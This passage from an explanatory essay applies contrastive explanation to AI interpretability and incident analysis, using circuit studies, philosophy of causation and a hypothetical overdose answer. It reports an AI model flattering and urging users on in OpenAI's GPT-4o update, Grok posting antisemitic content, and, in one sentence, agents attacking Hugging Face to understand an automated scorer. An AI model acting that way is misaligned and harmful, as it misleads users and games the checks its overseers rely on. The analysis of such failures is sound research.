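Changing the task had a clearer effect. Circuits for exact repeats contained about 14 per cent of the model's components, while those for inexact repeats, which differed in some letters, contained about 17 per cent. The circuit for inexact repeats also worked on exact ones, but the circuits for exact repeats did not fully recover the model's performance on inexact ones.

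### Different circuits for the same computation

If an investigator changes the foil and finds a different circuit, the cause may still be the same. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether different circuits necessarily carry out different computations. Their models had to copy the word that had followed a sequence earlier in the prompt. For example, given "A B C D", some unrelated words, and then "A B C", a model should produce "D". The researchers varied how common the words were in the training data but kept the copying rule the same, so any difference between circuits would not reflect a difference in the task.

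The study used the circuit-finding method of Conmy and colleagues on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model, it used three separate samples for each of four word-frequency bands and a mixed condition, which gave 75 circuits in total.

The team measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number in either. If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 50, the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33. In the largest model, circuits from different frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.366, only slightly below the 0.385 for circuits from separate samples of the same band. The low overlap between bands is therefore weak evidence of different mechanisms.

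They then tested whether the connections found in only one condition helped that condition more than the others. Starting with the connections common to all five conditions, they added those unique to one and measured how much accuracy improved on each condition. *Transfer efficiency* is the average improvement on the other conditions divided by the improvement on the condition the connections came from. A score of 1 means the connections help equally everywhere, and a score of 0 means they help only in their original condition.

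As a control, the team trained small models on a task with two rules. A word at the start of the prompt set whether the model should copy from the prompt or ignore it and use a memorised table. Before looking for circuits, the team disabled parts of each model and kept the six models in which the two rules clearly relied on different parts.

| | Copying words of different frequencies | Two different rules |
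|---|---|---|
| Overlap between samples of the same condition | 0.385 to 0.795 | 0.789 |
| Overlap between conditions | 0.366 to 0.763 | 0.211 |
| Transfer efficiency | 0.81 to 0.97 | −0.056 |

The ranges are across the five Pythia models, and the figures for the two rules are averages. The control shows that these tests can detect a real difference, but they detected almost none for word frequency. In the four larger models, connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99 per cent of the gap in accuracy between the fully shared connections and the complete circuits. Inserting the internal state from a prompt in one frequency band into a prompt from another also made the model give the first prompt's answer at least 94 per cent of the time.

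Connections helped their own condition more than the others, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. This advantage disappeared when the team replaced the missing values with zeros instead of values from a corrupted prompt, but zeros also damaged the larger models so badly that little was left to measure. In the largest model, circuits from rarer words scored 92.1 per cent on common words, while circuits from common words scored 71.7 per cent on rarer ones. The team attributes this difference to the rare-word circuits being larger.

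The study by Bayat Makou and colleagues shows that a different circuit is weak evidence of a different cause until the investigator knows how much circuits vary when the question stays the same. It can't show that changing the foil from "5" to a refusal is harmless, because they never changed the foil. Their search used KL divergence, which compares whole output distributions, and their corrupted prompts always removed the repetition.

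Other research finds that the comparison matters more. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which changing the corruption changed which components were found, and circuits from one template did not always work on paraphrases. It concludes that a circuit "depends sensitively on the chosen contrast". The sycophancy circuits that Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu found, and the limits of their refusal circuit, also depended on which runs they compared.

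The findings disagree partly because the researchers changed different things. In a second experiment, Bayat Makou and colleagues had models make a verb agree with its noun and varied how common the nouns were. Transfer efficiency was 0.94 to 0.99, and only one of the five models showed a statistically significant advantage for its own condition, of 1.9 percentage points. Wu and colleagues varied the sentence structure instead, and their agreement circuits sometimes had almost no overlap. Changing the sentence structure may alter the route from noun to verb, but using a more common noun does not.

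Zhang and colleagues propose to avoid the problem by finding circuits without comparison prompts. Their method collects gradients from several paraphrases of each prompt and looks for directions the gradients share. On 12 tasks in two small models, it did about as well as standard patching methods or better. But the team still tested its circuits by inserting values from corrupted prompts, and the measure of success it gives as an example is the logit difference between a correct completion and a contrasting one. An investigator using the method therefore still has to say what the model should have written instead.

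### What happens when nobody names a foil

Many analyses measure only the probability of the harmful token. The implied question is why the model wrote "50" rather than anything else. At a temperature of 1, the log-odds of the fact $a$ against all other tokens are

$$\log\frac{p_a}{1-p_a} = z_a - \log\sum_{b\neq a}e^{z_b}$$

If a small intervention changes each logit by $\Delta z$, the log-odds change by approximately

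$$\Delta z_a - \sum_{b\neq a} q_b\,\Delta z_b, \qquad q_b = \frac{p_b}{1-p_a}$$

The weight $q_b$ is the probability that the model writes token $b$, given that it does not write the fact. "Anything else" is therefore a weighted average of all the foils. Using the log-probability of the fact instead of its log-odds multiplies every effect by $1-p_a$ but does not change the ranking. The protein study's measure therefore implicitly used this kind of foil, a mixture of the other letters to which the model assigned high probability.

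In the dose example, the weights are 0.62 for "500", 0.38 for "5" and 0.004 for "I". Applying them to the five groups of components gives a score of 1 for the copied number and 0.76 for the adult-dose association. Readiness to answer scores 0.02, compared with 5 when the foil is a refusal, and caution scores −0.01 instead of −2. The analysis now barely addresses the safety team's question, and the most likely alternative is an even larger overdose.

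These scores are accurate only for small changes. Removing readiness entirely lowers the log-odds by 0.48, because "I" becomes more probable as readiness falls and so gets more weight. That is still only a tenth of what readiness contributes when the investigator names refusal as the foil.

In an analysis without a named foil, the weight of a refusal depends on how close the model came to refusing. With the same logit as "5", "I" would have had a weight of 0.27, and the analysis would have revealed a good deal about why the model did not refuse. The analysis is least informative when the model never came close to refusing, and those cases should worry a safety team most.

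### How to test a diagnosis across foils

An investigator can check how far a diagnosis depends on the comparison by changing one thing at a time:

1. **Write down the comparison.** Record the fact, the foil, the comparison prompt and the measure. If the measure has no named foil, calculate the weights to find out which alternatives it favours.
2. **Repeat the analysis without changing the question.** Use new samples of similar requests and keep the causes that appear in most runs. The overlap between runs shows how much variation to expect from noise.
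3. **Try another foil of the same kind.** It should match the original in form, so "5" should not become "five". Compare the overlap with the figure from the repeated runs, and check whether the largest cause has changed. Include the causes that favour the foil as well as those that favour the fact.
4. **Try a foil of another kind.** First divide the logit difference between the two foils among the components. This shows which contributions will change and by how much. Patching scores may not follow the prediction exactly, because they also include effects that pass through other components.
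5. **Restore the original foil and change the comparison prompt.** Remove one feature of the request at a time, such as the brand name or the strength on the packet. A cause that appears in only one of these comparisons may still be real, because the others may have held it constant.
6. **Intervene on each proposed cause and measure the result against every foil.** Removing the adult-dose association, for instance, corrects the dose but leaves the model far from declining. When testing whether a circuit works for another question, disable all the connections outside it. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that leaving in the other outgoing connections of the chosen components raised the accuracy of the fully shared circuit by 22 to 85 percentage points, which could make different circuits look interchangeable.

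## Whether there is a cause that holds for every foil

An investigator who tests the 50 mg answer against several foils may find a different main cause for each. It may be the assistant's readiness to answer when the foil is a refusal, the adult-dose association when the foil is 5 mg, and the copied number when the foil is 500 mg. The company's directors might then ask what *really* made the assistant write 50 mg. Contrastivists, philosophers who hold that all explanation is contrastive, think this question has no answer until the directors say what they are comparing 50 mg with.

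### The contrastivist argument and its critics

The argument has four steps:

1. One event can have several acceptable explanations, and none of them will do in place of another.
2. The event is the same each time, and the explanations don't differ merely because listeners have different tastes. What differs is the foil.
3. So what an explanation explains is always a contrast, "this rather than that".
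4. So no explanation is free of a foil, even when nobody has mentioned one.

A true answer about a contrast does not always explain the event itself. Gijsbers imagined a theatregoer whose preference explained which play he chose but not why he was in a theatre. This is a counterexample to the view that such answers always explain the event, which a critic could use to reject the first step.

The second step seems safe in simple cases. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Contrastivism*, warm air can explain why it is raining rather than snowing without explaining why it is raining rather than dry. The rain and the listener are the same in both cases. But van Fraassen also let the kind of reason vary separately from the foil, without limit. Wayne points out in *Scientific explanation and disciplinary goals* that this allows astrology, since someone who considers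 the stars relevant could explain a conductor's warping by the stars' positions at the time. If people can choose any kind of reason, the difference between two explanations might be a matter of taste after all.

*Explanatory Relevance and Contrastive Explanation* (*Philosophy of Science*, 2022) offers a way to limit the role of taste. It accepts that there are many kinds of explanatory relevance, but proposes that explanations always explain contrasts and that contrasts come in types. The type of contrast can then determine most of what van Fraassen left to the context of the question. The article tests this idea on an old debate between natural theology and natural selection about the structure of honeycombs.

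In the dose example, an engineer and a training team seemed to share a fact and a foil but want different kinds of cause. On this approach, their contrasts probably differ. The engineer wants to know why this run favoured "50" over "5", while the training team wants to know why the company ended up with a model that favours "50" rather than one that favours "5". Both questions can be answered, though not by citing the stars.

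The third step fails if philosophers can translate contrasts into plain facts. Christopher Hitchcock proposed in 1999 that explaining why P rather than Q is just explaining why P, assuming that one of the two happened. The measure that Jacovi and colleagues used for the profession classifier makes the same assumption. A contrastivist can answer that anyone who finds "Why P?" ambiguous will find the translation ambiguous too. Both sides can use the same measurement, so measuring a model won't settle who is right.

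Critics of the fourth step point to questions that seem to have no foil. For example, when a sample of copper burns with a green flame, someone might ask why there is a green flame here, without meaning green rather than red, or a flame rather than a green lamp. The contrastivist can insist that they mean "rather than there being no green flame here", but Ruben called this sort of addition "a tedious pleonasm". Gijsbers grants that such a question makes sense, but adds that whoever asks it wants to know everything that made a difference to there being a green flame, which people rarely want and nobody could supply.

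With a language model, "rather than not" adds more to the question than Ruben suggests, because it amounts to comparing the output with a weighted average of the foils. The directors could therefore get an answer without naming a foil, but it would mostly explain why the overdose wasn't ten times larger.

Gijsbers concludes that the two sides disagree only about what should be called an explanation. Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, calls this view compatibilist. It seems right as philosophy, but the directors still want to know whether one cause underlies all the separate diagnoses.

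### One history and many selections

On David Lewis's view, an event has a single causal history, which holds for every foil. A complete explanation would set out all of that history, and a foil only selects which part to report. For the 50 mg answer, the history includes every calculation in the run, the training that shaped the model, and whatever led the parent to ask. All of this stays the same when the foil changes, but a complete explanation would be too long for the directors to read in full.

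A shorter list of causes that together guarantee the outcome is not a good substitute. Gijsbers describes someone who sees a colleague fall past a third-floor window. A bystander explains that the colleague was falling past the fifth floor a second earlier and that nothing was in the way. Together with the law of gravity, this guarantees what the observer saw, but the observer is almost as puzzled as before. Similarly, a model's last internal vector fixes every token's logit, but telling the directors its values would not help them.

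Naming a foil narrows the causes an explanation could cite, but the list still has no end. Peter was falling rather than safely indoors because he had jumped, but also because he distrusted doctors, who had once amputated the wrong leg, and because no angel caught him. Gijsbers takes this to show that people rarely answer even contrastive questions in full.

One item in the history is unlikely to explain the 50 mg against every possible foil, because an investigator can usually choose a foil that shares whatever that item contributed. In the worked example, copying the number from the parent's message explains equally well why the model wrote "50" rather than "5", "500" or "I". It doesn't explain why the model wrote 50 mg rather than 50 ml, because those answers differ only at the next token, where having copied the number favours neither unit. A cause that holds for every foil on the company's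 list is still worth finding, because it would matter to both the safety team and the data team.

### Alternatives to the cause as well as the effect

Lewis assumes that the causes are already in the history before anyone names a foil. Other philosophers build contrasts into causation itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* distinguishes three versions: one gives the effect an alternative, one gives the cause an alternative, and one does both. Jonathan Schaffer defended the last of these in 2005. On his view, causal claims have the form

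$$c \text{ rather than } c^* \text{ causes } e \text{ rather than } e^*$$

and such a claim is true, roughly, if $e^*$ would have happened had $c^*$ happened.

In the toy model from the section on explainable AI, the assistant answers 50 mg if the search finds an adult page, answers 5 mg if it finds a child's page, and declines if it finds nothing. Finding an adult page *rather than no page* therefore caused it to answer 50 mg rather than decline, but did not cause it to answer 50 mg rather than 5 mg, because with no page it would have declined. Finding an adult page *rather than a child's page* did cause it to answer 50 mg rather than 5 mg. For Schaffer, "the adult page caused the overdose" is shorthand, and the context has to supply the alternatives to both the cause and the effect.

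Activation patching has the same four parts: the fact token $e$, the foil token $e^*$, a component's value $c$ on the parent's request, and its value $c^*$ on the comparison request.

Schaffer also uses contrasts to explain why some chains of causes seem to break. In an example he discusses, a dog bites off a terrorist's right forefinger, so the terrorist presses the detonator with his left, and the bomb explodes. The bite caused the left-handed press, and the press caused the explosion, but the bite doesn't seem to have caused the explosion. According to Schaffer, the two steps contrast the press with different alternatives. The bite made the man press with his left forefinger rather than his right, while the explosion depended on his pressing rather than walking away.

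This mistake is easy to make in an incident report. Suppose the brand name led the search to one page rather than another, and that page led the assistant to give a dose rather than decline. It doesn't follow that the brand name led the assistant to give a dose, since the other page may have contained one too.

Montminy and Russo (2015), in *A Defense of Causal Invariantism*, argue that causation needs no such implicit alternatives. On their account, $c$ causes $e$ if both happened and at least one relevant change to $c$ would have made a significant difference to $e$. Which changes are relevant depends on the circumstances and on general human norms, but not on who is talking. So if an assassin poisons a victim's coffee and the victim drinks it and dies, it is true in every conversation that the poisoning caused the death.

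Montminy and Russo also think Schaffer confuses a change in the conversation with a change in the facts. He says that the bite would count as a cause of the explosion if the dog was supposed to bite off the terrorist's head and took only a finger. They agree, but point out that this changes the facts about the dog. Similarly, whether the search could easily have returned a child's page depends on facts about the web and the search tool, and the company should check them before blaming the search for returning the adult page.

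For the toy model, the two accounts can agree on every claim that states both alternatives. They differ over whether "the adult page caused the answer" is true when neither alternative is stated. If Montminy and Russo are right, it is true, but the company can learn from it only that some change to the page would have mattered, not which change or whether the result would have been the right dose or a refusal.

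Vague alternatives cause further problems. In *Causation and contrast classes*, Robert Northcott also defends a four-part account. He allows several alternatives to both the cause and the effect, but finds that causation is well defined only if all or none of the alternatives to the cause are suitably related to the alternatives to the effect. "Finding the adult page rather than anything else caused 50 mg rather than 5 mg" appears to fail this test, because a child's page would have produced 5 mg but an empty search would not.

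Another dispute concerns absences. *The Absent Relata Problem* attributes to Schaffer the idea that, when an absence is to blame, what really does the causing is what would have happened without it. The paper rejects this and argues that absences are themselves causes. The company would run the same experiment either way, adding the missing instruction about age and checking whether the dose changes.

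### When chance selected the output

So far the causes have determined the outcome, but sampling leaves part of it to chance. The philosopher Carl Hempel held in 1965 that a hypothesis can explain an outcome only if it gives that outcome a probability above 0.5. Wesley Salmon and Richard Jeffrey concluded instead that a theory can explain an improbable outcome just as well as a probable one. For example, if each parent carries one A and one B version of a gene, a child has only a one in four chance of inheriting two As, yet the parents' genes and the way inheritance works still explain that outcome.

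Salmon thought the following case counted against contrastivism. Someone draws a green ball at random from an urn in which 20 per cent of the balls are green and the rest are red. Salmon held that the contents of the urn explain why the ball was green, but not why it was green rather than red. It therefore seems possible to explain something without a contrast.

In *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, Sober accepts both of Salmon's judgements but denies that they conflict with contrastivism. A contrastivist has to supply some foil, but the foil doesn't have to be red. The contents of the urn explain why the ball was green rather than purple, since the urn contained no purple balls.

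Sober goes on to propose a condition for contrasts of this kind. A true account $X$ explains why the fact rather than the foil occurred only if it describes what caused the fact and also what caused the foil not to occur, and if

$$P_X(\text{fact}) > P_X(\text{foil})$$

A fair coin fails the condition, so its fairness doesn't explain why it landed heads rather than tails. A coin biased towards tails is even further from meeting it. The next table applies the inequality to the four tokens in the dose example, at a temperature of 1.

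| Token drawn | Probability | Foils against which the probabilities can explain it | Foils against which they cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| "50" | 0.63 | "500", "5", "I" | None |
| "500" | 0.23 | "5", "I" | "50" |
| "5" | 0.14 | "I" | "50", "500" |
| "I" | 0.0016 | None | "50", "500", "5" |

The other half of Sober's condition rules out causes that also raise the probability of the foil. Readiness to answer raises the probability of "50" from 0.51 to 0.63, but it also raises the probability of "5" from 0.11 to 0.14. It therefore doesn't explain why the model wrote "50" rather than "5", even though "50" is more probable. Lipton's difference condition led to the same conclusion.

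Rare failures are harder. Suppose an update raises the probability of a 50 mg answer from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50, while 5 mg stays at around 90 per cent, and one parent gets the 50 mg answer. By Sober's condition, the update doesn't explain why this reply was 50 mg rather than 5 mg. In a similar case of his, somebody tosses a fair coin instead of one biased towards tails. Using the fair coin makes heads more likely, but it doesn't explain why the coin landed heads rather than tails. Van Fraassen's rule only requires an explanation to shift probability towards the fact, so the update would probably count as one.

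The company can avoid this dispute by asking why the probability of 50 mg is 2 per cent rather than 0.01 per cent, instead of asking about the draw. That contrast isn't random, because the same model with the same text and settings computes the same probabilities every time, apart from tiny numerical variations. Sober argues that a true deterministic account explains every contrast among the outcomes it covers, whereas a probabilistic account often explains only some of them and may explain none. The investigator can therefore, in principle, fully explain the contrast in probabilities, even if nothing in the distribution explains the draw.

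The same holds for many runs. Sober imagines 1,000 draws from the urn that give 205 green balls and 795 red ones. The contents of the urn explain why each red draw was red rather than green, but not why any green draw was green rather than red. Likewise, if the company ran the updated assistant 1,000 times and got 20 overdoses, it could not explain why any one of the 20 was 50 mg rather than 5 mg, though it could still explain why there were about 20 rather than none.

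Even the draw may have a deterministic explanation. Software usually produces its "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a number called a seed. If the logs include the seed and the other settings, an investigator may be able to repeat the run and show that the number drawn fell in the range assigned to "50". Sober accepts that such explanations are genuine, but he says they give more detail and unify less, because each draw may need its own explanation. They also give little help in fixing the assistant. A different seed would probably have spared this parent the wrong dose, but across many conversations the assistant would give the wrong dose just as often.

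### How far the answer depends on who is asking

People's interests and beliefs influence which foil they choose. Khalifa gives the example of Copernicus, whose critics asked why the stars looked fixed rather than shifting over the year. Only someone who assumed, at least for the sake of argument, that the Earth moved had reason to expect a shift. Copernicus replied that the stars were much further away than people had assumed. His critics' beliefs gave them a reason to ask the question, but the distance to the stars did not depend on those beliefs.

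According to Wayne, the philosopher James Woodward makes the general point that people's interests determine which question they ask, but that a fully specified question has only one correct explanation. In the dose example, the directors may care about refusals and the data team about correct doses, but both would calculate the same contributions for any one foil.

A fully specified question must include more than the foil. Schaffer's account also requires an alternative to the cause, and earlier sections showed that the comparison prompt, the replacement values and the measure can all affect a result. Two careful investigators with the same foil can therefore reach different answers without either being biased. If they also record these choices, they should be able to reproduce each other's figures.

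Wayne thinks Woodward's view leaves out too much. He argues that scientific communities with different goals can hold different standards of explanation, even when they share a theory. For example, some physicists model gravitational waves with methods from quantum theory that make physically impossible assumptions. They often treat these models as explanatory because the models help them understand the waves. But Wayne still requires an explanation to fit the relevant theory and its evidence, and its content must actually serve the community's scientific goal.

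Similar disagreements could arise over language models. One team might accept a heatmap as an explanation because it helps them predict errors, while another insists on an intervention. Wayne gives a reason to think both standards could be legitimate. But the teams would be disagreeing about what should count as an explanation, and their choice of standard would not affect what the model writes when someone removes the word "packet" from the prompt.

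Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, criticises the idea that philosophers should look for "the" objective causal relation between two events. He doesn't dispute that causal relations are objective, only that there is a single one, because events can be connected in many ways. The directors make the same mistake when they ask what really made the assistant write 50 mg. Their question can have several objective answers, but no single answer can replace all the others.

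Courts face a version of this problem when they decide whether a breach of duty caused someone's loss. According to Schaffer's *Contrastive causation in the law* (2010), it isn't enough to consider what would have happened without the breach, because the law requires a comparison with a specific outcome in which the plaintiff was better off. Broadbent (2009), in *Fact and Law in the Causal Inquiry*, argues that what counts as a cause in fact is partly a legal question. If the parent sued, the lawyers might argue over whether the model should have stated a correct dose or refused to answer. The company could run the model to test whether the missing instruction about age made the difference between 50 mg and either of those outcomes.

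## Choosing the foil after an incident

Most people who ask about an incident don't state a foil, unlike lawyers who argue over whether the assistant should have given the right dose or refused. A parent who writes "Why did your assistant tell me 50 mg?" leaves the company to guess which alternative the parent has in mind, much as Sutton had to guess what the priest meant.

### How people fill in a missing foil

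Besch and Gerstenberg studied how people make this guess. They wrote 15 vignettes, with three versions of each of five short scenarios. In one scenario, Sally opens a window. Depending on the version, she and Frank both want cooler air or only Frank does, and the air conditioning would work better or worse than the window.

Each of the 200 participants was in one of four groups. One group read the question "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose what the questioner meant: why Sally rather than Frank opened it, why she opened it rather than leaving it shut, or why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning. A second group judged what could happen next, without knowing what Sally had done. The third group knew what she had done and picked the alternative closest to it. The fourth picked what could have happened instead.

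The fourth group's judgements of what could have happened instead best predicted the foils that the first group chose. Across the 45 options, the correlation was 0.82, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what people expected beforehand. The fourth group's judgements alone accounted for 67 per cent of the variation in foil choices, and adding the other two kinds of judgement raised that only to 72 per cent. But the three kinds overlap heavily, so the study can't cleanly separate their effects.

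Besch and Gerstenberg think that learning what happened changes which alternatives come to mind. Suppose Frank wants cooler air and the air conditioning would work better than opening the window. Someone who doesn't know what happens next may expect Frank to do something. Once they hear that Sally opened the window, they may infer that she was hot too or wanted to do Frank a favour, and then wonder why she didn't use the air conditioning.

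The researchers told participants to assume that the questioner knew as much as they did. That assumption is rarely true after an incident. An engineer who knows that last month's version answered 5 mg will naturally ask what changed. The parent has never seen last month's version and may wonder why a chatbot gives out children's doses at all. If the engineer writes the company's reply, it could accurately explain what changed without answering the parent's question.

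A chatbot might make the same mistake when a user asks it to explain an answer. Besch and Gerstenberg gave the vignettes to four language models and collected 50 responses per question from each model. The table compares the models' choices with people's.

| | Variation in foil choices explained by what could have happened instead | Vignettes where the most common foil matched people's |
|---|---|---|
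| People | 67% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 37% | 10 of 15 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31% | 12 of 15 |
| Mistral 7B | 16% | 6 of 15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3% | 5 of 15 |

With three options per vignette, random guessing would match people's most common foil about five times in 15. The two larger models matched it much more often, but in a second analysis, none of the three kinds of judgement predicted any model's foils better than assuming all three were equally likely. Besch and Gerstenberg advise people to state the foil when they ask a chatbot a why-question.

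This advice is good for incident reports too, although the study's setting was quite different. Participants chose from three ready-made foils, and every scenario was about somebody's action in a particular situation. Besch and Gerstenberg also mention earlier research suggesting that people favour alternatives in which everyone follows the relevant norms. If that holds for AI failures, most readers of an incident report will be thinking of what the assistant should have done, while investigators often find it easier to compare the output with what an earlier version did.

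### Comparison methods from accident investigation

People who investigate industrial failures have long used actual comparison cases. The American management consultants Charles Kepner and Benjamin Tregoe described a well-known method in their 1965 book *The Rational Manager*. The investigator records what the problem is, where and when it occurs, and how large it is. Beside each of these facts, they write what the problem *is not* but could have been, then look for differences between the two and for any changes connected with those differences. A proposed cause has to account for every pair.

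Suppose the company finds more wrong doses in its logs and draws up this comparison:

| | Is | Is not, but could have been | What distinguishes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | Wrong doses for children | Wrong doses for adults | The assistant has to take account of age |
| Where | In the phone app | On the website | The app asks for one-line answers |
| When | Since the last update | Before it | The update introduced the one-line rule |
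| How much | Ten times too high | Slightly too high | Adults take ten times as much |

Every row is a contrastive question with its own foil. A web page that gives only the adult dose would explain the size of the error, but not why website users got the right answer from the same search results. The one-line rule fits all four rows if it makes the assistant give the adult dose without asking about age. The company can test this by removing the rule and seeing whether the errors stop.

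Using several foils rules out many causes that a single foil would not. But none of the foils in this table is a refusal, so the method would not show why the assistant gives doses at all. It can also mislead when there are two separate faults, because each may fit only some of the rows.

In *change analysis*, the investigator compares the activity that went wrong with a similar one that did not, lists every known difference between them, and works out what each difference contributed to the harm. *Change Analysis*, an appendix to guidance from the US Department of Energy (DOE), which runs nuclear sites, sets out these steps. The list should include differences that look irrelevant, such as a change of colour, because they may have indirect effects. DOE (2024) still includes the method among four that accident investigators commonly use.

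For a language model, a useful list of "every known difference" describes what the developers changed, such as the training examples, reward signals, standing instructions and search tool. Retraining can alter billions of parameters, and listing them all would not help.

The choice of comparison determines which causes the list can include. Comparing the model with last month's version shows what the update changed. Comparing it with a rival's assistant that declined the same request might show a difference in policy, though the company probably couldn't inspect the rival's system closely. Neither comparison shows a fault that both systems share, such as the lack of any check against a medical database.

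### Which missing safeguards explain the harm

After an incident, critics tend to list missing safeguards, such as a dose checker or tests on questions about children. As with the spoilt milk, the list could go on for ever. Lavelle and colleagues use the term *many absences problem* for the difficulty of deciding which absences explain the outcome.

David Lewis counted the absence of nerve gas in the air as a true explanation of why people are alive now, though one usually not worth giving. Lavelle and colleagues think it usually isn't an explanation at all, because people could die in so many ways that "Why are we alive rather than dead?" has no definite foil. If people in the next room are dying of nerve gas, the question does have a definite foil, and the absence of gas may be the right answer unless the survivors are immune.

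They change Lipton's difference condition so that an absence on the fact's side can count as an explanation if the corresponding event is present on the foil's side. In their example, the twins Roger and Giles go to sea, and only Roger gets scurvy. Giles eats fresh fruit and vegetables, and Roger doesn't. We can check this explanation by swapping the fact and the foil. The fruit and vegetables explain why Giles stays healthy when Roger doesn't, so their absence explains why Roger gets scurvy when Giles doesn't.

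The same swap can test whether a missing safeguard explains the error. Suppose the website has a dose checker and the phone app has none, and the website answered 5 mg. If the checker caught a draft answer of 50 mg and corrected it, its absence from the app explains why only the app gave the wrong dose. But if the website's model wrote 5 mg unaided, the missing checker doesn't explain why the two answers differed, though adding one to the app might still prevent the next overdose.

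When there is no actual comparison case, the investigator has to construct one. In an example from Lavelle and colleagues, Daisy's houseplant died because she didn't water it. Nobody else watered it either, but the assumed foil is a living plant that only Daisy watered.

This gives sensible verdicts, but they depend heavily on the choice of foil. The company might choose an unaided assistant that gives the right dose, while a medical regulator might choose a service where a pharmacist approves every dose. The missing pharmacist then explains the harm for the regulator but not for the company. No experiment on the model can decide which foil is better, because the two disagree about what should have happened. Once they agree on that, the explanation no longer depends on who is asking.

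The absence of a safeguard may not explain the harm, even if the safeguard belongs in the foil. Daisy's housekeeper could admit that he didn't water the plant but point out that it already had a fatal fungal disease, caused by months of overwatering. Lavelle and colleagues describe a *difference closure* test, which changes the fact's history to match the foil's and checks whether the foil results. This extends the recovery criterion from a single token to a whole history. If the company restores a missing instruction to ask the child's age and the assistant still answers 50 mg, the missing instruction was not the explanation. It is harder to test whether a missing human reviewer explains the harm, because somebody has to judge what the reviewer would have noticed.

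An omission can also have a cause worth reporting. In a longer version of the milk example, Clover always puts the milk away, but one morning she forgets because of a phone call about a job interview. Lavelle and colleagues say the call might be the better explanation, though it doesn't compete with the omission. At the company, an engineer might have dropped the instruction about age while rushing to meet a deadline. The company has to restore the instruction today, but knowing about the deadline could help it avoid losing another one.

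### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains why the new version behaved differently from the old one and, separately, why OpenAI released the new version at all.

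The first explanation concerns the reward signals that score a model's responses during training. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It also included changes involving memory and more recent data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

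The new signal could explain this contrast, because OpenAI used it to train the new version but not the old one. The same is true of the other changes, and OpenAI reports no experiment in which it retrained the model without one of them. It called its account an early assessment and said that each change "may have played a part". Each had looked beneficial individually, but the launch tests did not measure sycophancy, so their results can't show that any one change was harmless.

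Three days earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had said more simply that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". Both accounts use the previous version as the foil. The later account is less satisfying to read, but OpenAI was more candid in it about how many ways the two versions differed.

OpenAI's first repair does not help much in choosing between the foils. Late on the Sunday after the release, the company changed the model's system prompt. This reduced much of the harm before the company restored the previous version of the model, although nothing in its account suggests that a change to the system prompt had caused the problem.

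A user who received a flattering reply may have wanted to know why the model didn't give honest criticism. For that foil, a comparison with the previous version gives only part of the explanation. OpenAI says its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and a signal can only hold sycophancy "in check" if something else encourages it. Comparing the two versions doesn't reveal whatever encouraged sycophancy in both. Restoring the old version removed the increase in sycophancy, but not any flattery that the old version already produced.

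The decision to release the update rather than delay it needs a different explanation. OpenAI's standard tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it because of the positive response from users, and later called that decision wrong. Like Lewis with two invitations, OpenAI had a reason for each option, so the good results don't fully explain why it chose to launch. Its procedures partly explain the choice too. A bad result on certain safety tests could block a launch, but those tests mostly concerned malicious users, and OpenAI reviewed a model's general behaviour less formally.

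OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no sycophancy test in its launch process. The missing test could explain why OpenAI released the update rather than delaying it, but not why the new version flattered people more than the old one, because OpenAI had not tested earlier updates for sycophancy either. OpenAI could realistically have run such a test, since its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

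For the missing test to pass difference closure, the update would have had to score badly on it, and the bad score would have had to stop the launch. OpenAI could check the first condition by testing the withdrawn model, but it reports no such result. The second condition is doubtful, because OpenAI had used its existing evaluations of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches. It might have treated a poor sycophancy score the same way. The company has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behavioural problems block a launch, and it probably needed both changes.

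### xAI's Grok posts

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X when users tag it. On 8 July 2025, it published a series of antisemitic posts, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI suspended Grok's replies that evening.

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a change to the surrounding code brought back old instructions, which stayed in use for 16 hours. xAI said it had run "multiple ablations and experiments", removing parts of the instructions to see what difference they made. It blamed lines that told Grok not to worry about offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply in an engaging way, as a human would.

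According to xAI, these lines led Grok to follow earlier posts in a thread "as opposed to responding responsibly or refusing to respond". That names a foil, which incident reports rarely do, but it combines two. An instruction to match the tone of a thread might explain why Grok gave a hateful answer rather than a civil one, while a missing refusal might have more to do with safety training. (xAI's "as opposed to" contrasts outcomes, whereas METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, contrasted causes when it found that an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face seemed mainly motivated by understanding how an automated scorer worked rather than by stealing answer keys.)

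Two other contrasts matter for Grok: why the posts appeared on 8 July rather than a week earlier, and why they were antisemitic rather than merely rude. The table compares the proposed causes on both contrasts.

| Proposed cause | 8 July rather than a week earlier | Antisemitic rather than merely rude |
|---|---|---|
| Old instructions, back in use from 7 July | Explains, if xAI's tests were sound | Explains only in combination with hateful posts in the thread |
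| New public instructions, a few days old at most | Could explain | Does not explain by itself |
| Hateful posts that Grok was answering | Explains only if they had become more common | Could explain for replies in those threads |
| Training on posts from X | Explains only if the training had just changed | Could explain, but untested |

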